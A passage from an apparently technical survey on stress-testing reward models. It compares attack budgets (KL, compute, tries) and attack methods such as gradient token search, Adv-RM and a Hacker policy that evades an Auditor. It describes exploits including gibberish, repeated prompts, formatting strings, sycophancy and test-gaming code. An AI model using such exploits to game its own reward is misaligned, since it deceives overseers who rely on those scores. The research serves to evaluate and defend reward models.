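| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | over 99.99% |

The last column refers to the proxy score and equals *n*/(*n* + 1), because each of *n* + 1 random responses is equally likely to be the highest.

The derivation assumes that no response comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which gets a higher reward. More samples can only make that output more certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at *n* = 1,000. They also showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula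 is off by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. For long chat responses this error is negligible at ordinary values of *n*. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was too high by about 20 samples, and the same problem is likely with verifiers that check short final answers.

KL limits the success rate in a definite way. If the reference policy produces exploits with probability *w* and the attacker produces them with a higher probability α, then

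$$D_{\text{KL}}\;\ge\;\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{w}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-w}$$

An attacker who always succeeds (α = 1) needs at least log(1/*w*) nats. Before any special training, the policy of Lyu and colleagues produced a known exploit pattern about once in 9,200 responses, so a policy that always produced one would be at least 9.1 nats away from the original policy. If one in 10,000 of the original policy's responses is an exploit, an attacker with a budget of 1 nat can produce exploits in at most about 16 percent of its responses.

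### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

For a single optimization method, KL is a good yardstick. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. But reinforcement learning spent far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, whether good or bad. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only like log *n*, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from an already altered policy. The gain in gold score also followed a different curve:

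$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

As before, *d* is the square root of the KL, and α and β are fitted constants. By this formula, a trained policy's gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks, compared with four times for best-of-n. If a tester stops both attacks at 10 nats, best-of-n will have searched 60,000 samples per prompt, while the trained policy may have barely begun to exploit the reward model.

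Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising either score. For example, an attacker might open every response with an unusual greeting. A small but well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal within a tight KL limit.

How far the proxy score can rise within a given KL depends on the shape of its distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policy can reach any chosen average reward at a KL as close to zero as one likes. Such a policy makes extremely high-scoring responses slightly less rare. For example, suppose the chance that the reward exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³, so rewards above 10,000 have a probability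 of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward and requires only 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but requires only 0.0003 nats. With a light-tailed reward, the largest possible gain shrinks to zero along with the KL. For normally distributed scores, 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

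This problem affects average score inflation more than success rates. In the example, only one response in a thousand gets an extreme score, so an attempt-level success rate would be about 0.1 percent. The result also depends on heavy tails, which may not exist in practice. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They caution that future reward models could have heavier tails.

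They also ran a gradient-guided token search against Starling, which took about eight hours on an H100 GPU. The highest-scoring string it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference policy. A policy that used this string in 1 percent of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, the same as best-of-n with about 1.7 million samples, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy that always used the string would be about 1,340 nats away. KL is a sensible limit on a trained policy, which has to reach an exploit through gradual changes in probability, but it greatly overstates the effort needed by an attacker who already has the string and can simply paste it into a response.

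Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for limiting chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so a response that the reference policy would almost never write adds far more to chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million, and the one with 0.0003 nats has about 100 million. For best-of-n without repeated responses, the chi-squared divergence is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). This is 7.3 for 16 samples and 499 for 1,000, so unlike KL it grows almost in proportion to the number of samples.

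Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee about quality. If the proxy and gold scores have a correlation of *r* on the reference policy's responses, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with both gains in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores. Take the earlier example of a reward model with a correlation of 0.89. Best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 1.77 standard deviations on average, so the gold score must rise by at least 0.6. With 100 samples, the lower limit is −0.8, and the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

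The experimental case for switching from KL to chi-squared is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues. With each penalty at its best setting, the median gold score was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty gave 9.16. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL results over five runs (0.27). Chi-squared is also harder to estimate from samples, because rare responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average. As an attack budget, it shares KL's main weakness, since it becomes extremely large when the attacker pastes in a string.

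### Compute, money and human hours

GPU-hours can combine training, sampling and scoring in one number. They also show whether an attack uses most of its compute once or on every prompt. Training the Adv-RM attacker took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or about 192 GPU-hours, after which each new prompt takes little compute. Textfooler needs no training, but it has to produce many variants for every prompt.

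If an attack takes *F* GPU-seconds once and *c* for each of *N* prompts, it takes *F*/*N* + *c* per prompt. Suppose writing and scoring one response takes one GPU-second for either attack. On 128 prompts, Adv-RM takes about 5,400 GPU-seconds per prompt and Textfooler at most 100. The two use equal compute at around 7,200 prompts if Textfooler makes 100 variants, or 15,000 if it makes 50, and beyond that Adv-RM uses less. With the compute Adv-RM uses on 128 prompts, an attacker who does no training could draw about 5,400 samples per prompt, so a test that gives both attackers four samples is far from equal in total effort. But a developer who will train on hundreds of thousands of prompts may reasonably care more about the compute needed for each additional one.

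A reported total can easily leave out some of the computation an attack needs. Bukharin and colleagues put ordinary training at 224 GPU-hours, with 32 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 192 for the policy. They put two rounds of adversarial training at 672 GPU-hours. That equals exactly three reward models and three policy runs, so it seems to omit the second reward model that the attack needs. They also tried three values for the second model's weight, and a full training run for each would have tripled the computation needed to find one working attacker. They give a single figure for attacker training for all targets, although scoring a response with a 340-billion-parameter model takes about 40 times as much computation as with an 8-billion-parameter one.

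An hour on an A100 is not equivalent to an hour on an H100, so a paper that reports GPU-hours has to name the hardware. A cost in dollars avoids this problem and can also include API fees and wages. At two dollars per GPU-hour, Adv-RM's attacker training would cost $384. But prices change, and large companies pay less than small ones, so a paper that gives a cost in dollars should also give the physical quantities, such as GPU-hours.

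Human hours are the hardest to account for. Adv-RM needs no human knowledge of particular exploits, which Bukharin and colleagues present as an advance, but people still designed and tuned the attack's reward. Someone who writes exploits by hand may spend days finding the first and minutes on each variation. An expert who knows the reward model's training data also gets more done in an hour than a newcomer. Researchers should at least log the time spent developing an attack separately from the time spent applying it to each new reward model, and record what the people involved knew at the start.

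### Giving two reward models an equal attack

To compare two reward models, a tester can give the attacker equal compute against both, stop both attacks at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, or stop both when the proxy score has risen by the same number of standard deviations. These choices can give opposite rankings. Suppose a tester attacks a small and a large reward model by reinforcement learning, with the same reference policy and settings, and each training step takes twice as much compute against the large model. With equal compute, the attacker gets half as many steps against the large model.

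| Reward model | GPU-hours | KL (nats) | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10% |
| Small | 20 | 20 | 2 | 30% |
| Small | 40 | 80 | 3 | 60% |
| Large | 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| Large | 40 | 20 | 3 | 40% |
| Large | 80 | 80 | 4 | 70% |

The large model looks more robust at 40 GPU-hours and at a proxy gain of three standard deviations. In both cases, the attack succeeds on 60 percent of prompts against the small model and 40 percent against the large one. At 20 nats, the small model looks more robust, with an attack success rate of 30 percent compared with 40 percent for the large model.

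Comparing reward models at equal attacker compute is useful when the concern is outside attackers with limited resources. However, it favors large reward models simply because they are slow to query, and that advantage disappears as hardware gets cheaper. Comparing them at equal KL is useful to a developer who limits KL during training, provided that the method and the reference policy are the same for both models.

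Comparing results at equal proxy gain shows how much of a given rise in score is undeserved. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against KL. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold score, and later reached a higher peak gold score. As another way to put proxy scores on a common scale, they rescaled each model's scores so that the differences best predicted the gold model's preferences. If an attacker can't raise a reward model's score by three standard deviations, there is no success rate to report at that level. The tester should record that the attack fell short, because leaving the model out could remove the most robust one from the results.

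### Several budgets, and attacks that stop early

Reporting results at a single budget can also be misleading when success rates grow at different speeds. One reward model might fail on 20 percent of prompts after ten tries and 25 percent after 1,000, while another goes from 5 to 60 percent. The second model is more robust to an attacker who makes ten tries but much less robust to one who makes 1,000. Since success often grows slowly with the number of tries, budgets that increase by a constant factor (1, 4, 16, 64) show the growth better than evenly spaced ones.

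The extra results can be almost free. In best-of-n, a tester who has scored *N* responses can estimate the result for any smaller *n*, as Gao and colleagues did. If no scores tie, the response with the *i*-th lowest proxy score is the winner in a random selection of *n* with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Suppose that only one of eight responses is an exploit, and it has the second-highest proxy score. It has the highest score in 29 percent of the possible subsets of four, but never in the full set of eight. More samples can therefore lower the success rate when the attacker has to submit the top-scoring response.

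For reinforcement learning, a tester can save the policy at intervals and measure each version. This works for Adv-RM because its learning rate stayed constant. It would not work for Tiwari and colleagues' token search, which starts with blends of many tokens and gradually forces each position towards a single real token over the 1,000 iterations. The search may not have produced a usable string halfway through, so a result for 500 iterations requires a separate run.

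Many attacks stop as soon as they succeed, which saves effort but makes that effort harder to summarize. Suppose an attacker has up to 50 tries on each of 100 prompts. It succeeds on 60 of them after an average of five tries and uses all 50 on each of the rest. That is 2,300 tries in total, or about 38 per success. The five-try average leaves out the failures, so it would hardly change if the tester raised the limit and the attacker used more tries on prompts it can't break. A report should therefore give the limit, the total number of tries and the number of prompts on which the attacker reached the limit.

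The attacker's effort also depends on the stopping rule. Beirami and colleagues analyzed an attacker that stops once a response reaches a set proxy score, without consulting a judge. If a share *w* of ordinary responses meets that threshold, the attacker needs 1/*w* tries on average and ends up log(1/*w*) nats from the reference policy. The table compares this with best-of-n for responses long enough that repeats are negligible.

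| Method | Average tries | KL (nats) | Chance of outscoring one reference response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Stop at the top 1/16 of scores | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |
| Stop at the top 16% of scores | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% |

Sampling until a response passes a score threshold gives higher proxy scores than best-of-n for the same average number of tries, but lower scores for the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on whether the budget is measured in tries or KL, even though both attacks only sample from the reference policy and read the proxy score. Setting the threshold also takes extra effort, because the attacker must first learn the distribution of ordinary scores. With a threshold at the top 1/16 of scores, the attack takes 16 tries on average, but about 4 percent of runs take more than 50.

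A KL penalty during reinforcement learning can act like early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't change the gold score at any given KL. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If the result holds, a stronger penalty only shortens the attack, and the KL the policy reached is a better measure of the attacker's effort than the size of the penalty.

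## What kinds of attackers are used, and what can each one find?

Two attackers with the same budget can find different exploits because they search different sets of responses. Best-of-n finds only responses that the reference policy already generates. A program that swaps words reaches only texts close to its starting text. Some attackers use no information from the reward model, some use its scores, and others use its weights to compute gradients. Attackers also differ in whether they learn from earlier attempts and whether they produce natural text.

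| Attacker | What it needs from the reward model | Does it learn? | Natural text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edits | nothing | no | usually |
| Search over edits | scores, sometimes gradients | no | partly |
| Best-of-n sampling | scores | no | yes |
| Reward-guided decoding | scores of unfinished responses | no | mostly |
| Gradient search over tokens | gradients | it optimizes one string | no |
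| Policy trained on the proxy score | scores | yes | yes, unless scrambled |
| Policy trained with an extra signal | scores, plus a second model or internal activations | yes | yes |

Zhang and colleagues sort earlier attacks on reward models and language-model judges in a similar way. People designed the attacks by hand in nine of the 11 works they list. One work used gradients, and one, Adv-RM, used reinforcement learning.

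### Fixed edits and searches over edits

A fixed edit makes the same kind of change to every response without querying the reward model. RRM, for example, pairs a prompt with a response written for a different prompt. It never succeeded in the tests by Bukharin and colleagues. Fixed edits take almost no compute, but they find only weaknesses that someone has already thought of.

An attacker that can see a reward model's scores can build up many small edits. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) start from a response that annotators rejected and edit it until it outscores the one they preferred. Their search keeps 16 versions at a time. Each step makes 16 edited copies of every version, scores all 256, and keeps the best 16, at most eight of which may come from the previous step. With a limit of 512 steps, attacking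 one response can take about 131,000 queries to the reward model.

They propose edits in several ways. The simplest inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words. Another asks a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from its context, for replacements that fit the sentence, so the result reads more naturally. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate how much the score would change if token *b* replaced token *a* at position *i*:

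$$\Delta R \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_i} R$$

Here *e* is a token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the search computes the actual score of each candidate.

This setup needs no new judge, because the edited response keeps the label "rejected". The label stays correct when the edits are typing errors, but a masked language model might replace a wrong word with the right one, and the improved response would then count as an exploit. The noise floor also matters, because a reward model misranks some pairs before anyone edits them.

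Tamber and colleagues use a looser rule for another attack, which inserts an unrelated sentence into a preferred response. They count any rise in score as a success. If the inserted sentences moved scores up or down at random, half of the insertions would count as successes.

Searches over edits are good at finding sensitivity to spelling, word choice and stray sentences. They are unlikely to turn a plain wrong answer into a persuasive one backed by invented evidence, because that would take many coordinated changes, and most of them wouldn't raise the score until the others were in place.

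### Sampling and reward-guided decoding

Best-of-n can find an exploit only if the reference policy sometimes produces it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a known exploit pattern appeared about once in 9,200 ordinary responses. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one exploit is 0.17 percent in 16 samples and about 10 percent in 1,000. To be selected, the exploit must also outscore every good response in the sample.

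Reward-guided decoding steers the response while it is being written. Pathmanathan and Huang use it in a method called REFORM, which looks for bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores. To find bad responses, they first need a policy that reliably writes them. They get one by training a language model on preference data with the labels swapped, so that it learns to produce what annotators rejected. At each position, REFORM takes this policy's five most likely next tokens, adds each to the unfinished response and asks the reward model for a score. It then picks the token

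$$y_i=\arg\max_{v\,\in\,\text{top 5}}\Big[R(x,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

where π⁻ is the policy trained on swapped labels and *y*₍<i₎ is the text so far. The second term favors likely tokens, which keeps the response fluent, and α sets its weight.

REFORM searches for good responses with low scores by starting from a normally trained policy and picking tokens that lower the score. The paper's formula for this case adds the fluency term to a quantity that it minimizes. As written, the formula would favor unlikely tokens when α is positive, so the fluency term needs a minus sign to match the paper's description.

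The method needs only the reward model's scores, but at five queries per token, a 200-token response takes 1,000 queries. It also depends on the reward model scoring unfinished responses sensibly, although it was trained only on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on earlier work that found these scores good enough in practice.

The REFORM paper tested its method on reward models built from Mistral 7B and trained on two safety datasets, Anthropic HH and PKU BeaverTails. It compared REFORM with two other methods, making random changes to responses and asking a language model to alter particular attributes. Each method had one try per test example. REFORM did better at finding good responses that the reward models scored low, where the other two methods failed.

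An attack success rate counts the opposite error, bad responses with high scores. REFORM was only about as effective as the other methods at finding these, and it often found none. Choosing from ten or more tokens instead of five uncovered more failures but made the text less readable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that guidance from the reward model helps find unfairly low scores, but much weaker evidence that it helps find exploits.

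Even without an attack, the reward models in this experiment ranked only 63.28 percent of test pairs correctly on Anthropic HH and 68.75 percent on BeaverTails. A variant identical to the original response would therefore have counted as wrongly scored on about 37 percent of Anthropic HH pairs and 31 percent of BeaverTails pairs.

Pathmanathan and Huang also used the failures as new training data. They selected the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranked most confidently, and generated a good and a bad variant for each. They describe a filter that keeps only variants that fooled the reward model, but the Anthropic HH dataset grew by 4,253 pairs, two for every pair selected, and BeaverTails grew in the same proportion. Either every search succeeded or these sizes don't reflect the filter. On average, the retrained models were more robust to added verbosity,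 repetition, misspelling and capitalization, and their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than two points.

### The three tiers of *Reward Under Attack*

Tiwari and colleagues used fixed edits, gradient search and reinforcement learning in one test of process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution. They describe the three methods as tiers of increasing pressure.

GPT-4o generates the fixed edits, which need no access to the reward model. Four types keep the reasoning intact by rephrasing, adding words, removing words, or reordering the text within a step. The other four break the reasoning or its link to the question by pairing the solution with a different question, changing the numbers in the question, removing the question, or adding an invented assumption. A good reward model should give nearly the same score after the first group of edits and a much lower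 one after the second. This test covered only the two larger models, whose scores changed little after the first group but stayed too high for some of the broken solutions.

The gradient search looks for tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Text consists of separate tokens, so it can't change gradually in the direction of a gradient. The search gets around this by giving each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. The reward model receives a corresponding blend of embeddings, which can change smoothly. Since no real text produces such a blend, the search also has to push each position towards a single token. It maximizes

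$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B}R(q,\tau\oplus e)\;-\;\lambda\,\Omega(e),\qquad \Omega(e)=-\sum_{i}\sum_{v}p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}$$

where *B* is the set of questions *q* with flawed solutions τ, *e* is the inserted sequence, and *p* is the probability of token *v* at position *i*. The penalty Ω is the entropy of the distributions. A position split equally between two tokens adds 0.69 to it, while a position with one certain token adds nothing. Tiwari and colleagues raised the weight λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations. The search was therefore free to use blends at first and had to settle on real tokens by the end.

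The smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, was very vulnerable. The search used eight flawed solutions to 2024 competition problems. The researchers then added the string it found to eight solutions to 2025 problems.

| Tokens added | Mean score on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.335 |
| 50 | 0.529 |
| 100 | 0.924 |

The optimized strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Because one string worked across different problems, the weakness can't depend much on the content of the solution. It also doesn't depend on the exact string. The volume under the score surface was 2.2 times as large around the 100 optimized tokens as around random tokens, so slightly altered versions also scored well. However, there were only eight held-out solutions, so even if the string worked on all of them, the true success rate could be as low as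 63 percent.

For the reinforcement learning tier, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 problems, with the reward model's score as the only reward. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The Skywork-1.5B score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent.

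To test how much of the gain came from style, they then rephrased the trained policy's solutions to held-out problems without changing the mathematics. Solutions from the untrained policy averaged 0.246, and those from the trained policy averaged 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, removing 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57 percent the "content component". The policy still solved almost nothing, so this component shouldn't be read as better mathematics. Some of it may come from exploits that still work after rephrasing, such as long and elaborate derivations that lead nowhere. The 43 percent is also uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. If rephrasing lowers all scores somewhat, part of the drop is unrelated to what the policy learned.

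A reward model that resists one tier of attack may still fail at the next for a different reason. The gradient search has more access to the reward model than reinforcement learning does, but it can only add a string to an existing solution. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can change the whole solution, which is how it fooled the Qwen model after the gradient search had failed.

### Why a policy trained only on the proxy score is often a weak attacker

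An obvious way to attack a reward model is to train a policy on its score for too long. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy this way, but its responses rarely met the strict rule because many were still good.

The strict rule counts only very bad responses, and nothing in the training rewards low quality. A reasonable reward model gives most good responses high scores, so improving the response is one way to raise the score, and at first often the easiest. The policy may also learn an exploit, such as using too many headings, which can raise the proxy score more than the response deserves and still leave the response better than average.

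The curves of Gao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how bad such a policy should be. Without a KL penalty, the square root of the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so at three times the best number of steps it is about three times its best value. By their formula for reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score is then 3(1 − log 3), or about −0.3, times the peak gain, which would make the average response only slightly worse than before training. If gold scores were normally distributed, their spread stayed the same, and the peak gain were one standard deviation, about 5 percent of responses would be bad enough for the strict rule. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the low success rate is not surprising.

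Yet Tiwari and colleagues also trained their policy only on the proxy score, as did Zhang and colleagues, and both policies learned to get high scores for worthless text. The difference is probably whether the policy could raise its score by giving better answers. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters could hardly solve the competition problems, so it mostly could not produce better answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary requests, which it could answer well.

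Zhang and colleagues scrambled everything their attacker wrote, using two different methods. With either method, the text no longer answers the prompt, so the attacker can't raise its score by writing better answers, and any gain is undeserved. The milder method relies on different models numbering their vocabularies differently. The Qwen-based attacker produces a list of token numbers, which the Llama-based target's vocabulary turns into unrelated text. Responses scrambled this way had an average score of 33.64, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers.

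Scrambling also changes which exploits the search can find. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and a normal language model almost never samples multilingual gibberish. With the scramble, every sample is gibberish, so the algorithm can compare different kinds of gibberish. But this attacker can't find persuasive errors, flattery or padding, which are more likely than gibberish to appear in ordinary training.

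### Adv-RM, a policy trained to make two reward models disagree

Adv-RM rewards the attacker for writing bad responses that are still readable. It adds a second reward model as a rough stand-in for true quality. Bukharin and colleagues first standardize both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also require the target reward model's score to exceed *T*(*x*), the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

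Their first idea was to maximize the disagreement between the two models. But the models can disagree about a good response, for example when one scores it 1 and the other 4. They therefore changed the objective to reward a low score from the second model. With *R*₁ for the target and *R*₂ for the second model, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-25 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

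The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, depending on the run. The deduction of 25 is meant to make any response below the threshold worse than any response above it. (The paper subtracts a constant *C* and sets it to −25, which would add 25 points, so one of the two signs must be a mistake.)

Some invented scores show why each part matters. The table sets λ to 10 and the threshold to 0.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Full reward | Equal weights (λ = 1) | No threshold |
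|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, but overrated by the target | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bad, and fools only the target | 1.5 | −2 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Bad, and fools neither model | −3 | −3 | −28 | −28 | 27 |
| Good, or bad and fools both models | 2 | 2 | −18 | 0 | −18 |

With the full reward, the response that fools only the target gets by far the highest reward. With equal weights, it ties with an ordinary response that the target overrates, so the reward doesn't favor the bad one. Without the threshold, the highest reward goes to a response that both models correctly rate as terrible.

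The training algorithm, RLOO, compares the reward of each of the attacker's four responses to a prompt with the average reward of the other three, and makes responses that beat this average more likely. The researchers collect responses throughout training and keep only those that the target scores above the threshold and whose value of *R*₁ − λ*R*₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

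Bukharin and colleagues removed one part at a time in the synthetic setting and measured success under the strict rule:

| Version of the attack | Strict success rate (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full Adv-RM | 92.91 | 2.27 |
| Without filtering | 73.27 | 3.94 |
| With equal weights | 16.41 | 3.13 |
| Without the threshold | 0 | 0 |

The results fit the invented example. The attack without the threshold probably failed because it found responses that deserved their low scores. Filtering matters less than the other two parts, since even without it nearly three-quarters of the responses were exploits. A low reported success rate can be misleading, because a poorly chosen weight λ can make the same target look more than five times as robust.

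The attack found a different weakness in each of the larger reward models. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt. The attacker found this weakness without any hint, which is its main advantage over fixed edits.

Adv-RM tends to miss exploits that fool both reward models, the case in the last row of the table. It can't distinguish these exploits from good responses, so training pushes the attacker away from them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that such exploits may go unnoticed. For example, two reward models trained on similar preferences may both favor long or flattering answers, and Adv-RM would then be unlikely to find either bias. The attacker's responses also weren't very diverse. The researchers suggest this is why adding more than about 1,000 of them to the training data made the resulting policies worse.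 An attacker can therefore reach a success rate of 100 percent by using a single weakness on every prompt.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing, a policy trained to evade a detector

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* replaces the second reward model with a detector that learns during the attack. A policy called the Hacker tries to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small neural network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers in its last layer before the score, and estimates the probability *A* that a response is genuine. The Hacker maximizes

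$$R(x,y)+0.5\log A(x,y)-0.1\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The second term deducts 0.05 points from the Hacker when the Auditor assigns a 90 percent probability that a response is genuine, and 2.3 points when that probability is 1 percent. The KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text close to that of the reference policy, so this attacker, unlike the one built by Zhang and colleagues, is unlikely to produce gibberish.

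The Auditor needs examples of exploits, and the Hacker's high-scoring responses can't all serve, because some are good. The researchers select them with a score made of two parts:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

*G* is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the dataset's preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. *C* compares directions in activation space and is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred response does. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, *G* is 2. If *C* is 0.2, *S* is then 1.6, which suggests an exploit. If *C* is 0.9, *S* is only 0.2, which suggests that the Hacker's response scored well for the same reasons as the preferred one.

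The two networks take turns training. At first the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates, and later only when the Hacker is evading it. The Auditor also keeps training on past exploits that are still hard for it to detect, so the Hacker can't succeed by reusing an old one.

The experiments covered three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code that games its tests. A Hacker policy trained only on code gaming had a sycophancy rate of 58.7 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for the reference policy, which shows that training on one exploit can lead to another. A Hacker trained on all three reached 68.9 percent. These rates measure the policy's behavior, not whether the reward model gave each response a high score, so they don't show how often the reward model fails.

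*Adversarial Reward Auditing* also compares three ways of rewarding the Hacker, and the results support the explanation for the weak over-optimized policy. The yield of verified exploits was 0.71 with the logarithmic term, 0.63 with a subtracted penalty proportional to 1 − *A*, and 0.44 with the reward multiplied by a power of *A*. The last yield was low because multiplying drew the Hacker towards writing good responses, which get both a high score and the Auditor's approval.

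The Auditor distinguished exploits from good responses fairly well. Among responses with proxy scores above 0.85, it gave good ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. Its average AUC across the three kinds of exploit was 0.82, meaning it ranked a random good response above a random exploit 82 percent of the time. That is useful for guiding a search, but a tester still needs a separate gold score to count successes.

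One comparison in the paper gives indirect evidence that Adv-RM misses some kinds of exploits. The researchers retrained reward models on exploits from either Adv-RM or the Hacker, then used those reward models to train policies. The Hacker's exploits led to less hacking in all nine combinations of language model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, sycophancy was 47.6 percent with Adv-RM's exploits and 43.1 percent with the Hacker's, compared with 67.6 percent for ordinary training. The paper attributes Adv-RM's weakness on the exploits it misses to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. The gaps are modest, though, and Adv-RM's policies scored slightly better on every measure of usefulness.

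The Hacker needs the reward model's internal activations, which a tester often can't get for a commercial model. Its selection score also treats the preference data as correct. If annotators preferred flattering answers, a flattering response would differ from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred one does. *C* would then be close to 1 and *S* close to zero, so the flattering response would not enter the Auditor's training data as an exploit.

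## How can one tell a robust reward model from a weak attack?

A low attack success rate has two possible explanations. The reward model may have few exploits within the attacker's reach, or it may have many that the attacker failed to find. What a tester wants to know is how well the best possible attack would do:

$$\alpha^*(R,B)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(B)}\alpha(R,a)$$

Here 𝒜(*B*) is the set of all attacks that the budget *B* allows, and α(*R*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* on reward model *R*. Leaving aside sampling and judge errors, the measured success rate of any attack is only a lower bound on α\*. A rate of 90 percent therefore shows that the reward model is weak, even if the attack is crude, while a rate of 2 percent is compatible with an α\* anywhere from 2 to 100 percent.

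Researchers who defended image classifiers faced this problem early. Other researchers had quickly refuted most of the published defenses, so Carlini, Athalye and colleagues collected advice on testing such defenses in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them.

### Three tests that disagree about one reward model

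The table compares three tests that Tiwari and colleagues ran on process reward models. It shows only one of the fixed edits, the invented assumption, which should lower a solution's score a lot. For the token search, it gives the average score of eight flawed solutions before the search and the highest average for any length of inserted string.

| Reward model | Change after an invented assumption | Token search, before and after | Policy trained on the score |
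|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | not tested | 0.237 → 0.954 | score above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
| Skywork 7B | −0.15 | 0.287 → 0.352 | not tested |
| Qwen 7B | −0.78 | 0.658 → 0.437 | score 1.0, accuracy 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looked robust in the first two tests. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length moved its score by only 0.01 on average, while adding an invented assumption usually removed most of the score. The token search ended with a score well below its starting point, and Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the model "resists optimization entirely". But the policy trained on the model's scores earned a perfect average score by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

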